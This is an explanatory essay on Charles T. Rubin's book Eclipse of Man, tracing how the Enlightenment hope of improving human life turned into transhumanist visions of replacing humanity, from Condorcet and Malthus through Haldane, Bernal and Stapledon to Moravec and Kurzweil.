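# Charles T. Rubin's Eclipse of Man and the history of the idea that progress ends in surpassing humanity

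## What does Eclipse of Man argue?

In *Eclipse of Man: Human Extinction and the Meaning of Progress* (Encounter Books, 2014), the American political scientist Charles T. Rubin gives a critical history of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. He traces this view back to the Enlightenment and argues that, over about two centuries, the hope of improving human life became a hope that something better would replace humanity.

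Rubin is professor emeritus at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh, where he taught political philosophy, and has long written for The New Atlantis, an American journal about science, technology and ethics. He came to the subject from environmental politics. Hudson Political Studies' profile *Charles T. Rubin* lists *The Green Crusade* (1994), on the roots of environmentalism, and some work on the danger of asteroid impacts.

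### What Rubin means by extinction

Rubin (2014) opens *Eclipse of Man* with the prophecy that "Mankind will surely destroy itself." He lists versions he grew up with, including nuclear winter, famine, and sterility caused by pollution, then adds a newer one, that people may destroy what they now are while making themselves into something better. The older prophets wanted to prevent the end they foretold, but Rubin writes that for transhumanists the end of man as we know him is "the deliberate goal sought".

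Rubin uses "transhumanist" broadly, to include people who call themselves posthumanists, extropians, singularitarians or advocates of "H+". Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to surpass human understanding at a point they call the singularity. The groups disagree about a good deal, including politics, but Rubin thinks they share an idea that Stewart Brand put at the front of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, the counterculture's handbook of tools: "We are as gods and might as well get good at it."

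A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans but so changed that it no longer counts as human. In an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, also published in The New Atlantis (2008), Rubin describes how transhumanists expect posthumans to come about. The nanotechnology that repairs a damaged eye could also sharpen a healthy one, and a technique that sharpens an existing sense will probably make new senses possible too. Eventually, minds might run as software in machines or merge with other minds.

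"Extinctionist" is Rubin's word for people who both predict and welcome the replacement of humanity by its creations. He introduced it in 2003 in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, an essay in the first issue of The New Atlantis. Extinction, he wrote there, would come about through some mixture of people choosing to become machines and people losing an evolutionary competition with machines. A few humans might live on in something like a zoo or a reservation. Only losing the competition is extinction in the biologist's sense, since everyone who chose to become a machine might claim to be still alive. Rubin counts that choice as extinction too, because the result would no longer be human.

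*Rebooting Human Nature*, a Law & Liberty review by someone Rubin thanks in his acknowledgements, explains the reasoning. To imagine a perfected human being, transhumanists have to treat the mind as the real self and the body as a replaceable support. A perfected mind would then have little use for the quirks that made it one person's mind, and would see them as faults. So if the perfecting worked, no recognisable person would remain.

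Much of the argument depends on the word "extinction", which not every reader has accepted. Palmer (2016), in *Review of "Eclipse of Man, Human Extinction and the Meaning of Progress"*, found it confusing and thought "evolution" was the better term. Using the word also assumes an answer to the philosophical question of whether a person could survive the move into another kind of body. A transhumanist who believes she would survive it will not agree that she is asking for anyone's extinction. Rubin does argue the point, chiefly against the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but "extinction" fairly describes what they want only if that argument succeeds.

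### From Bacon to the question of the book

Rubin traces his question to the seventeenth century. In a passage from the introduction that The New Atlantis reprinted, he contrasts two attitudes to suffering. The ancients saw misery as a fact of life to which they could only resign themselves. Then, with Francis Bacon and René Descartes playing leading roles, people began to see poverty, illness and even death as "challenges to our ingenuity in the here and now", and stopped linking them to anything beyond this life. Bacon supplied the motto, "the relief of man's estate", by which he meant using knowledge to improve the conditions of human life. Rubin says little about when or why the older outlook gave way, which he remarks scholars love to argue about, but he takes the change itself as undeniable.

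Rubin does not want to reverse it. He writes that the new outlook has had "marvelous success" and has let more people live longer, wealthier and healthier lives than ever before. He also grants the transhumanists that the desire to alter the human condition runs deep and that attempts to act on it have a long history.

Rubin cannot see how anyone moves from wanting people to flourish, which is philanthropic, to rejecting humanity altogether. Wanting a future without people looks to him like the opposite of philanthropy, and he asks whether anybody really means to adopt it as a standard for how the world should be. He argues that intelligence, pleasure and power may be good in certain human settings but become meaningless, perverse or destructive outside them. Someone who sets out to maximise intelligence as such, whoever or whatever has it, has therefore stopped improving human life.

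Transhumanists tell the same story with a different ending, as the 2008 New Atlantis essay acknowledges. They regard themselves as the true heirs of Bacon and Descartes and defenders of human dignity against disease, decay and death. On this view, human beings are the creatures that refuse to accept what nature gives them, so correcting the flaws in their own design is simply their next step.

Rubin replies by asking where the correcting is supposed to lead. Change is progress when it brings people closer to some goal. Yet many transhumanists, Kurzweil among them, compare the gap between posthumans and present humans to the gap between humans and bacteria. If the comparison holds, nobody alive can say what posthumans would value, and so nobody can say whether their world would be better than this one. Rubin concludes that transhumanism "can really promise only change". The objection applies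 most strongly to the distant future. A cure for dementia is progress by standards that people already hold, and Rubin never suggests otherwise. He objects to the step from such cures to a future that no present standard can measure.

### The essays before the book

Rubin worked towards the book for more than a decade. In a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, he already names Bacon and Descartes as the extinctionists' ancestors and recognizes "some distance" between relieving man's estate and eliminating man. He suggests that an "evolutionary faith" connects the two, because people who think of humanity as one link in a chain that leads to higher intelligence will care more for the later links than for their own. But he jumps from the seventeenth century to Moravec and Kurzweil with little in between except *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's Victorian novel about a people who destroy most of their machines.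 He began to fill that gap two years later, also in The New Atlantis. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited* studies a 1920s debate between the biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the philosopher Bertrand Russell over whether moral progress would keep pace with science. One of its headings, "The Real Meaning of Progress", became the title of the book's last chapter.

In between the history and the philosophy there was also a question of persuasion. Most people do not want their species to end, so how do advocates win them over? Rubin (2006), in *The Rhetoric of Extinction*, looked for the answer in four recent books:

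- *More Than Human*, by Ramez Naam, a former software developer at Microsoft
- *Citizen Cyborg*, by James Hughes, then executive director of the World Transhumanist Association
- *Radical Evolution*, by the journalist Joel Garreau
- *Rebuilt*, Michael Chorost's memoir of losing his hearing and getting a cochlear implant

Rubin observes that all four authors rely heavily on examples of illness or disability, where nearly everyone sympathizes with the patient. They then add the premise that whatever treats can also enhance. In Naam's example, computer-assisted sight for the blind could also let sighted people see parts of the spectrum now invisible to them. Rubin calls this a "bait and switch", because the argument draws readers in through compassion but then leaves individual choice as the only standard for deciding what to do with the technology.

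Rubin also finds an inconsistency in it. Calling something a disability assumes some norm of health, and a norm that justifies treatment might equally justify refusing to go beyond treatment. Chorost, for example, is glad that he can hear nearly as other people do and does not complain that his implant leaves out the high pitches that dogs can hear. Rubin adds that Naam and Hughes, for all their optimism, never systematically consider what a bad person might do with these powers. Pimps would be interested in an implant that switches sexual desire on and off, and armies could use one that induces rage.

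The point about health is a stronger objection to the rhetoric than to the policy. An advocate could stop appealing to a norm and say that pain and lost abilities are bad regardless of what is normal. The four authors also don't ignore limits entirely. Hughes has a detailed plan for rationing treatments and enhancements by quality-adjusted life years. Rubin mentions the plan but complains that such proposals reduce everything to safety and fair distribution. They leave out whether a given power is worth having, which he considers the question that matters.

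### The thesis

These essays describe a way of thinking but don't fully explain where it came from. In the book, Rubin argues that transhumanism grew out of a crisis in the Enlightenment idea of progress. Thomas Malthus had argued that population tends to outgrow the resources that feed it, and Charles Darwin had argued that species arise through competition and chance, with no goal. Transhumanists accept much of both arguments but still want history to have a direction. They try to keep a concept of progress "that appears normatively meaningful" (a phrase The New Atlantis quotes from the book) by moving the goal beyond humanity.

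Rubin considers this one of the main themes that unify the book. He said so in The New Atlantis when he replied to a hostile review, and added that he announces it on page 15.

### How the book makes the case

The book has an introduction and five chapters:

1. "The Future in the Past" is the history proper. It begins with the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who believed that human abilities could improve without any fixed limit, and ends with Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal in the 1920s.
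2. "Discovering Inhumanity" concerns the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Its scientists assume that humanity holds no special place in the universe and that any civilisation they find will probably be more advanced. Rubin takes this as practice in looking up to minds that are not human.
3. "Enabling Inhumanity" is about nanotechnology, the building of things molecule by molecule. Rubin sets *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer Eric Drexler lays out its promise, beside Neal Stephenson's darker novel *The Diamond Age* (1995).
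4. "Perfecting Inhumanity" deals with the redesign of memory and intelligence, and with Moravec and Kurzweil.
5. "The Real Meaning of Progress" contains Rubin's reply, a case for more modest hopes that take human limits seriously.

The opening chapter of Rubin's *Eclipse of Man* runs about 35 pages, according to the table of contents. The Claremont Review of Books' *A review of Eclipse of Man* names six figures from the part of the history that chapter covers, among them the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov and the French astronomer Camille Flammarion. At that length, Rubin has room for a telling passage or two from each writer but not for much about who read whom.

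Rubin's method is close reading. He asks what the author of each text thinks a good life would be, then follows the answer to its consequences. The texts include novels and films as well as essays, and he begins his chapters with short stories of his own. In the last chapter he discusses three versions of the myth of Icarus, the boy who flew too near the sun on wings his father had made. He dwells on Pieter Bruegel's painting of the scene, in which a ploughman goes on ploughing while Icarus drowns in a corner of the picture. Rubin gives art this much space because, in a phrase that the Law & Liberty reviewer quotes, it gives a "realistic and morally nuanced picture" of what is at stake. Unlike a manifesto, a novel has to show somebody living with the new technology on an ordinary day.

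The historian Nathaniel Comfort complained in *Posthumans' Inhumanity to Man* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016) that "a good third" of *Eclipse of Man* was plot summary. Rubin replied in The New Atlantis that he had counted 9 pages of plot summary out of 215, or about 4 percent, and that the rest was analysis.

Rubin does not try to forecast technology in the book. In a 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, he argued that anyone who dismisses the extinctionists on technical grounds is betting that we already know the limits of human ingenuity, and that both sides are guessing about feasibility. So he suspends disbelief and asks whether the promised future would be good. His moral argument therefore doesn't depend on whether new engineering results make that future look more or less feasible. But the book gives no estimate of how likely any of this is, and a reader may wonder why a vision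 that might never come true deserves 200 pages.

Rubin argues that visions of the future have effects whether or not they come true. He compares transhumanism with Marxism, another "grand vision" that offered its followers a place in the vanguard of history. He expects the real future to differ from the one transhumanists describe, but he thinks their picture of it will still influence decisions that people make for other reasons. Law & Liberty's reviewer repeats two of his examples. Doctors may one day send tiny machines into cancer cells to replace or destroy them, and an army may want to sharpen its snipers' sight with implants much like those that already treat macular degeneration. Allowing either could be sensible, but Rubin worries that people will approve each such step on its own merits without asking where the steps lead.

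## How did the hope of improving human life become a hope of replacing it?

Rubin begins his history with the Marquis de Condorcet, an abolitionist who helped lead the French Revolution in its early days. Condorcet wrote *Outlines of an Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while he was hiding from the revolutionaries. He died in prison the day after his arrest. In the book, which was published the following year, he never suggests that anyone should replace humanity.

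### Condorcet, Malthus and Darwin

Condorcet expected improvement to build on itself. Freer and richer societies would teach more people, and better teaching would turn what once took genius into common knowledge, so each generation would start from a higher point than the last. Better food, sanitation and medicine would lengthen life, as would an end to great poverty and wealth. Educated parents might even pass their improved faculties on to their children. He called this open-ended improvement perfectibility. "Certainly man will not become immortal," he wrote, but he expected the average lifespan to keep rising for ever. Rubin sees a hint of accelerating progress here, and remarks that later writers were less modest about immortality.

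Thomas Malthus answered in 1798 with *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, which names Condorcet in its subtitle. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while the food supply grows by at most a fixed amount in each period. His example starts with seven million people in Britain and just enough food for them. He then assumes, generously, that farmers could feed another seven million every 25 years.

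| Years | Population (millions) | Food for (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus calculated that if nothing checked Britain's population, it would reach 112 million after a century, and 77 million of those people would have nothing to eat. He did not expect Britain ever to reach that number, because hunger, disease, late marriage and what he called vice would hold the population down long before then. He argued that some such check must always operate, so extra food leads to more people rather than better lives.

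He also attacked Condorcet's claim about lifespan, arguing that a limit can exist even if nobody can say where it lies. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep kept producing animals with the small heads and legs they wanted. Nobody could name the smallest head they would ever reach, but they would never breed a sheep with a head as small as a rat's.

Charles Darwin read Malthus in 1838 and saw that if more creatures are born than can survive, any variation that helps its owner to survive and breed will spread, and over many generations new species will form. "Fitter" here only means better at leaving descendants in a given place, so a parasite that has lost its eyes can be as fit as an eagle. Rubin calls evolution "a kind of natural progress" in his opening chapter, but in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes from the book, he says mainstream Darwinians have done all they can to remove "any taint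 of progress" from it. Darwin wavered on progress too, and near the end of *On the Origin of Species* he expected bodies and minds to "progress towards perfection".

Rubin thinks much of the later debate about progress comes from the tension among Condorcet, Malthus and Darwin. If Malthus is right, population growth will consume the gains Condorcet hoped for. If Darwin is right, the struggle for existence will produce new kinds of creature, but nobody has a reason to call them better. And if improvement has no limit, the improved creature may eventually stop being human. Transhumanists, Rubin writes, "reconcile and assimilate these ideas by advocating the end of humanity". They would escape scarcity by leaving the planet or the body, and replace blind selection with design. Condorcet's endless improvement would then continue in beings that are no longer human.

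Someone could hold all three ideas without reaching that conclusion. Condorcet himself asked what would happen if the population outgrew its food supply, and answered that by then people would choose to have fewer children. Such a population could keep improving its life on Earth and stay human. The tension leads towards replacement only for people who also want unlimited growth, or who come to think, as several of Rubin's later figures did, that a stable, contented humanity would be a failure.

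### Reade and the invention of immortality

William Winwood Reade, a Scottish-born explorer and failed novelist who corresponded with Darwin, published *The Martyrdom of Man* in 1872. He had set out to give the interior of Africa its place in history, but the finished book begins with the origin of the solar system. It went through eighteen English editions by 1910, and Rubin counts W. E. B. Du Bois, Cecil Rhodes and H. G. Wells among its admirers.

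Reade explained progress by giving nature a purpose. In his account, war, famine, slavery and religion all serve ends that the people involved never intended, because nature "uses evil as the raw material of good". He thought higher things grow out of lower ones in the same way, and traced scientific curiosity back to animals searching for food and artistic genius to "monkey imitativeness". Rubin observes that explaining the higher by the lower allows for remarkable possibilities, since if a cell could become a genius, a genius could become something greater.

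Reade's last chapter predicts the next steps. Chemists will make flesh and flour in the laboratory, so food supply will no longer limit population as Malthus had argued, and population will "mightily increase". Science will end disease, and then "immortality will be invented". The Earth will be too small by then, so people will cross the "airless Saharas" between the planets and settle other suns. In a passage that First Things' *Early Transhumanism* reprints, Reade complains that our present bodies "belong to the lower animals" and says that science will transform them by means we could not understand even if someone explained them. He then addresses the "pure and radiant beings who shall succeed us on the earth".

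Reade regarded these beings as humanity's heirs, although what he describes sounds like replacement. He asks them to remember that they owe their happiness to people of his own day working in libraries and dissecting rooms, and he calls the whole process "human growth". His idea of nature also fits badly with Rubin's thesis that transhumanists start from a view of nature as having no goals. Rubin says that Reade differs from most similar writers today on this point. One reader of The New Atlantis objected to the general thesis, saying that transhumanists have made evolution into a "mother-goddess" who hands down a moral order, a description that fits Reade very well.

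### Fedorov, Flammarion and Wells

The Claremont Review of Books lists two more nineteenth-century figures in Rubin's history, who wanted quite different things. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's common task was to defeat death and resurrect every ancestor who had ever lived. He wanted armies to stop fighting and work on controlling nature instead, and the resurrected to live on other planets. Fedorov rejected human limits as firmly as any transhumanist, but he did not want to replace anyone.

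The astronomer Camille Flammarion took the opposite approach in his novel *La Fin du monde* (1894). Humanity survives a comet in the twenty-fifth century and lives on for millions of years, until the last man and woman die on a cold, dry Earth. Humanity's end is an ordinary event in a universe where life continues on many other worlds.

H. G. Wells is missing from the Claremont list, and the opening pages of Rubin's history mention him only as an admirer of Reade, but he belongs here because J. B. S. Haldane later revised his kind of story. Wells took his view of evolution from Darwin's defender T. H. Huxley. According to *Man of the Year Million*, a later essay on Wells, Huxley saw the history of life as like a game of snakes and ladders, in which the apparent winners had the furthest to fall. In an 1893 essay, Wells imagined human descendants with enormous heads and shrunken bodies. In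 *The Time Machine* (1895), humanity has split into the helpless Eloi and the Morlocks who eat them. Nobody plans the changes in these stories. Haldane kept the immense spans of time but had biologists direct the changes.

### Haldane and Russell

In 1923 Haldane, then a biochemist at Cambridge, gave a discussion club called the Heretics a talk that was published as *Daedalus or Science & the Future*. He opened with scenes from the First World War and asked whether science would destroy humanity or turn people into appendages of machines. Most of the rest was about biology. He counted farming and alcohol among the great biological inventions of the past, and argued that each of these inventions began as a "perversion" and ended as a ritual that nobody questions. He thought that drinking a cow's milk, for example, must once have seemed indecent.

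Haldane presents his predictions as an essay written 150 years in the future by "a rather stupid undergraduate". A new microorganism has turned the sea purple and produced a glut of food. Fewer than a third of English children are born to a mother, and the rest are grown outside the womb, a process called ectogenesis. The student reports all this without surprise because Haldane wanted to show how completely people adapt.

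In a 2005 essay in The New Atlantis, Rubin charges that Haldane "transforms 'might makes right' into the hallmark of moral progress". He argues that if morality is only people's adjustment to conditions that science has changed, no standard remains by which to judge the change, and whoever can change the conditions also decides what counts as good. Rubin adds that Haldane gives no evidence of any age that recoiled from milk. A shift in opinion also does not show which side was right. People once opposed both sanitation and birth control, and one would have to judge each objection on its merits.

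Parts of *Daedalus* support the charge. Its closing pages describe "mythology and morals" as provisional, and its hero, who helped a woman to mate with a bull, takes pride in his "ghastly" mission. But Rubin also quotes Haldane's remark that a change in the scale of human power "will render actions bad which were formerly good", and he leaves out the two examples that follow, epidemic disease and patriotism. When nobody could stop a plague, people counted resignation as a religious virtue, but once they understood hygiene, doing nothing became an offence that deserves punishment. Patriotism has become far more dangerous because of modern weapons.

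In both examples the underlying value, that it is bad for people to die needlessly, stays the same, while new powers change what it requires of us. Someone who believed that might makes right would have no reason to worry about power, but Haldane compares humanity to a baby holding a box of matches and says the outlook is hopeful only if morality can keep up. He also hopes that science will magnify injustices until ordinary people can't bear them, which assumes that people can recognize an injustice. Rubin asks what Haldane means by "injustice" and gets no answer. Here Rubin's criticism holds, because Haldane relies on a standard he never states and so cannot say whether the student's world is better than his own.

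Bertrand Russell replied to Haldane in *Icarus, or the Future of Science* (1924). He thought science would mostly serve whoever already held power. He compared people to dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive. People have likewise kept instincts for power and rivalry, which do similar harm in an industrial world. Haldane had imagined voters choosing between breeding programmes ("Vote for Smith and more musicians"), but Russell expected "elderly medical men" in government offices to breed an obedient population.

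Russell also considered a technical cure. Scientists might learn to make people kinder by injection, and a secret society of physiologists could kidnap the world's leaders and treat them. But the physiologists would have to be kind already, or they would sell their skill to armies that wanted fiercer soldiers. The remaining possibilities were self-destruction or world government under one dominant power, perhaps the United States. Rubin replies that virtue can sometimes compete with greed, and he takes his example from Russell's own text. The Quakers refused on principle to misstate their prices, and their businesses did well.

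Rubin sums up the debate neatly: "Russell disarms virtue, Haldane relativizes it." His claim that both men reach "the same anti-human conclusion" is weaker. For Russell, it depends largely on a closing remark that the collapse of civilization might be preferable, and Rubin himself calls such statements "glib and world-weary".

Haldane went much further in "The Last Judgment" (1927), a story that looks forty million years ahead. People on Earth have learned to live for thousands of years and satisfy all their instincts, and natural selection has stopped. Their use of tidal power slowly changes the Moon's orbit until the Moon comes close enough to break apart and destroy all life on Earth. Meanwhile, explorers spend half a million years trying to land on Venus, which turns out to be too hot for humans and to have too little oxygen.

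Most people accept the end. A minority decides, in Haldane's words, that "though men died, man should live for ever", and over ten thousand years breeds itself into a type that can live on Venus. These people are unhappy because they no longer fit the world they are born into, and Haldane treats their unhappiness as something they must suffer to evolve again. Their descendants join their minds into a superorganism and prepare another race for the outer planets.

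The New Atlantis essay concludes that for Haldane happiness means stagnation, so progress can't be measured by it. This is the clearest break with Condorcet in the whole history. Condorcet wanted longer and better lives for people, while Haldane's settlers give up their own well-being so that something descended from them will survive. But Haldane still calls those descendants "man", and nobody in the story kills the people of Earth to make room for them. He also presented the story as a myth, not a forecast. Nathaniel Comfort, in Issues in Science and Technology, blames the ruin of Haldane's Earth on "intrinsic selfish individualism". That is close, but the people of Earth do more of the damage by never planning far enough ahead.

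### Bernal's altered and unaltered humanity

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal turned such visions into something like a programme. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) identifies three enemies of reason: the forces of nature, the human body, and people's own desires and fears. He imagines progress against each in turn while the other two stay fixed, then combines the results.

Bernal starts with space. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so anyone who wants the rest must leave. He describes hollow globes about ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids, that would each house twenty or thirty thousand people. The globes would grow, reproduce and compete for sunlight and raw material, repeating on a larger scale the struggle over limited resources that Malthus and Darwin described. Eventually the pressure would drive some of them to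 other stars.

Bernal turns next to the body. He complains that a civilized worker's limbs are "mere parasites" that use up nine-tenths of the energy in food. People would spend their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short cylinder with an artificial blood supply and connect its nerves to instruments, such as eyes for X-rays and arms of many sizes. The brain might last three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand. Bernal expects the first patient to be a scientist with a broken neck who would otherwise die. This is the step from treatment to enhancement that Rubin later called a "bait and switch", though Bernal is open about where it leads, writing that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end".

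Bernal reasoned that if a nerve can connect to a machine, it can also connect to another person's brain. Small groups would link up to share thoughts, then stay linked. New brains would replace those that died, while the group kept its memories and sense of self. Barring accidents, it would never die. Later still, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells, and the last descendants might become clouds of atoms that communicate by radiation. Bernal stops there and says this "may be an end or a beginning".

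The third enemy might prevent all of it. Bernal admits that the bodily changes will disgust readers, as they disgusted him. Psychology might teach people to satisfy their simpler desires so well that they lose interest in science, and the whole race might settle into "an idyllic, Melanesian existence" of eating, friendship, dancing and song. Or humanity might split in two. He notes that evolution seldom transforms a whole population, and that "more fish remain in the sea than ever came out of it". Scientists and people who think like them, about a tenth of the world, would go on changing while the rest enjoyed peace and plenty. The scientists would run the world's machinery and use psychology to keep everyone else docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom".

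Bernal thought fears of an immediate split between altered and unaltered humans were unfounded, because science needs recruits from the whole population and scientists feel loyal to the rest of humanity. But he expected both obstacles to weaken with time. The altered humans might then reduce the number of unaltered ones until they were no longer an inconvenience. Or the altered humans might move into space and leave the Earth to the old humanity, as a zoo whose inhabitants don't know they are in one. Bernal thus anticipated the zoo that Rubin imagined for leftover humans in his 2003 essay.

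Issues in Science and Technology gives a compressed version of this, in which Bernal "predicted" a race of cyborg rulers over blissful, ignorant "Melanesians". The rulers and the ignorance are in the book, but Bernal uses "Melanesian" only once, for a possible fate of the entire species, not as a name for unaltered humans. He also treats the split as one possibility among several. His estimate of "about an even chance" is for his general scheme of space settlement and altered bodies, "or something like it".

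Of these writers, Bernal comes closest to being an extinctionist in Rubin's sense. He predicts humanity's replacement with some confidence, but it is less clear that he welcomes it. He says the zoo ought to please both sides but "somehow it fails", and he ends the book with a question about what people will want.

Bernal's reasons also differ from those in Rubin's thesis. He thinks that "permanent plenty" is within reach, and he asks what humanity will be for once nobody is hungry. Life on Haldane's doomed Earth is comfortable too. Malthusian scarcity explains why these writers send people into space, but not why they want people to stop being human. To want that, they also had to believe that a satisfied humanity has nothing left to do.

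### Stapledon's eighteen species

The philosopher and novelist Olaf Stapledon took Haldane's story much further. His *Last and First Men* (1930) covers two billion years and eighteen human species, who live on Earth, then on Venus and finally on Neptune. Some fly and some are telepathic. One species consists of giant brains that turn on the people who made them, find that they have limits of their own, and design a successor.

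Stapledon, like Wells, is absent from the Claremont list, but Rubin discusses him at length in his 2005 essay in The New Atlantis. Rubin finds that civilizations in the novel rise and fall in a cycle, and most species destroy themselves just when they try to become more than they are, either by creating their successors or by misusing their science. He also finds that power over nature, bodies and minds generally grows across the cycles, and eventually extends to the past. The last men, who know that the Sun will soon destroy them, use that power to send their history back to us, and they try to seed other worlds with life.

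Rubin thinks the mystical passages near the end of Stapledon's novel probably aren't satire. He suggests that Stapledon saw something the others missed, which is that the wish to transcend humanity may really be a wish to transcend the world, and could lead to genuine religious faith. Readers who don't share Rubin's interest in religion can still find a more damaging point in the novel. Rubin argues that if each stage of Haldane's progress has values that the other stages can't recognize, only a being of the far future could look back and judge whether it had all been worthwhile. Stapledon's last men are in that position, and they call the story a tragedy.

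## How does Rubin link this history to Moravec, Kurzweil and AI?

Stapledon's last men send a message back through time to tell us how history turned out. Astronomers have listened for a similar message from other planets since 1960. In his history, Rubin places this search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) between the visionaries of the 1920s and the engineers of the 1980s.

### Superior beings from elsewhere

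SETI researchers start from the assumption of mediocrity, that humanity holds no special place in the universe. We have only just learned to signal across space, so anyone we hear from has probably been doing it for longer. *When SETI Succeeds*, a book on what contact would mean, calls other civilisations "probably much older" than ours and predicts that contact will do humanity more good than any other event of the next thousand years.

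In a discussion at Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar exploration, the science writer Keith Cooper complains that astronomers treat altruism as the natural end point of evolution. They reason that a civilisation that has lasted a long time must have given up war, but Cooper points out that this doesn't follow. Nobody has met any aliens, so these descriptions of them mostly reflect what their authors think humanity should become.

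Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) is about what meeting aliens might do to us. As Catholic World Report's *To Be, Or Not To Be (Human)* retells the plot, aliens called the Overlords take charge of the Earth and end war and want. They are preparing the way for a generation of superhuman children, who are born to human parents but give up their bodies and merge into a single mind that roams the galaxy. The older generation loses the will to live, and the children's transformation destroys the planet.

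Stapledon was a major influence on Clarke, and Centauri Dreams' *Stapledon's Hawk* (2022) gives this novel as the example. The merged mind also resembles Haldane's superorganism and Bernal's linked brains. Once again, a comfortable humanity is a stage on the way to something higher, though Clarke's humans neither choose nor cause the change. Rubin doesn't dismiss the book, and Catholic World Report's reviewer adds that C. S. Lewis admired it for giving humanity a grander aim than comfort.

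Transhumanists, unlike SETI's supporters, want to cause it. Both groups admire superior minds, but transhumanists are less modest about human minds. In a passage of the book that The New Atlantis quotes, Rubin says they reject the assumption of mediocrity and give humanity a special place as the species that can take over its own evolution.

### Drexler's machines and Stephenson's people

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* offered molecular technology as a means. Drexler writes that people have handled atoms in bulk, from flint tools to silicon chips, whereas molecular technology would handle them individually, "with control and precision". The book's foreword describes devices that travel along the capillaries and repair living cells. They would let us heal disease and reverse ageing, "or make our bodies speedier or stronger than before". The foreword moves from treatment to enhancement within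 a single sentence, a step Rubin called a "bait and switch" in other authors.

Malthus's problem remains even with the new machines. The Claremont Review of Books lists hopes and fears from Rubin's summaries, including the worry that people might multiply faster than they can reach new supplies.

Rubin contrasts Drexler with Stephenson's *The Diamond Age*. As Nathaniel Comfort explains in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Drexler relies on people being free to choose how and why to modify themselves. Stephenson imagines a society that has both nanotechnology and this freedom, but it is governed by selfishness, and its people wrongly believe that better technology must bring a better society. Comfort suspects that Rubin is really criticizing libertarianism here and using nanotechnology only as a foil.

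That may be so, but Rubin also argues more generally, in a passage quoted by Catholic World Report, that "limited and flawed creators" will probably pass on their flaws to whatever they create, and that powerful tools may help human vices to flourish. Although a novel is not evidence of what nanotechnology would do, Stephenson makes readers ask what people will want when they can make nearly anything. Drexler's emphasis on choice leaves that question open, and Bernal had ended his book with much the same one.

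### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to leave the body behind altogether. At Carnegie Mellon University, he worked on robots that navigate on their own, with funding from NASA and the US military, among others. In his 2003 essay in *The New Atlantis*, Rubin calls Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) perhaps the "ur-text" of transhumanism.

Moravec starts from pattern identity, the claim that a person is a pattern of information that the brain and body happen to run. "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved," he writes. "The rest is jelly." Our bodies change greatly between infancy and old age, but we still count as the same people, so Moravec concludes that no particular body is essential. On this view, a machine that ran the same pattern would be the same person and could keep backup copies.

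Moravec thinks humanity will have heirs even if some people never make the move. He expects intelligent machines to overtake us, and he expects these "mind children" to treat us as parents. Minds without bodies could merge and travel at the speed of light. They would spread out from the Sun, "converting nonlife into mind", and if they met another such civilisation they might negotiate a merger. In the end the whole universe might become one thinking being.

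Rubin sees older ideas in Moravec's vision, including Bacon's desire for power over nature and Descartes's separation of mind from body. Moravec adds what Rubin calls an evolutionary faith, the belief that although chance produced us, the minds we make will finally give the universe a purpose. Those minds might even resurrect the dead. Fedorov hoped for this too, but he wanted his ancestors back for their own sake, and Rubin doubts that machines would care.

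Competition continues in this future too. Moravec admits that his immortals will have to go on replacing parts of themselves to keep up with rivals, until each is "a completely changed being" whose old memories lie in an archive. He says the main benefit of transferring a mind is to "temporarily coddle the sensibility and sentimentality of individual humans".

### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, who invented reading machines for the blind, describes a gentler route. According to his law of accelerating returns, technological progress speeds up exponentially because each advance supplies better tools for making the next. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one example. In a recent book quoted in Human Life Review, Kurzweil expects nanotechnology to extend our brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud". We would merge with AI and multiply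 our computing power by millions.

This is Condorcet's idea of improvement that builds on itself, with a growth rate added. Rubin also finds Malthus in it, since in both theories growth that nobody chose carries humanity towards a limit, which is hunger for Malthus and the singularity for Kurzweil. In remarks quoted by Big Think, Rubin says the 1970s "were lousy with" exponential thinking, though the Club of Rome and the biologist Paul Ehrlich used it to predict the collapse of civilisation. The comparison is a reason to distrust anyone who treats a growth curve as destiny, but it doesn't show whether Kurzweil's curve is correct.

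Kurzweil presents the merger as a choice, though he also warns that people who refuse to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate" (quoted in The Nation, 2026). Rubin thinks competition would make that choice hollow. As Law & Liberty explains his argument, enhanced people might produce so much more than everyone else that the rest would have little to contribute. Anyone who opted out would be "freely" accepting a much lower place.

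### Rubin's arguments against stepping aside

In the 2003 essay in The New Atlantis, Rubin asks who would enjoy everything that Moravec and Kurzweil promise. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. They recommend the machine future by offering what people want, such as immortality, perfect health and unlimited satisfaction.
2. People want these things because they have bodies that age, fall ill and die.
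3. The machines would not have such bodies. They would think much faster than we do, forget nothing, and decide for themselves which human traits to keep.
4. So the people who want these goods would not be there to enjoy them, and nobody alive can judge whether the machines' own goods would be better.

Rubin asks us to picture a lemur, a distant ancestor of ours, trying to imagine a good human life. The lemur would panic in our world, and he expects that we would panic in Moravec's world, where "any sufficiently advanced benevolence may be indistinguishable from malevolence".

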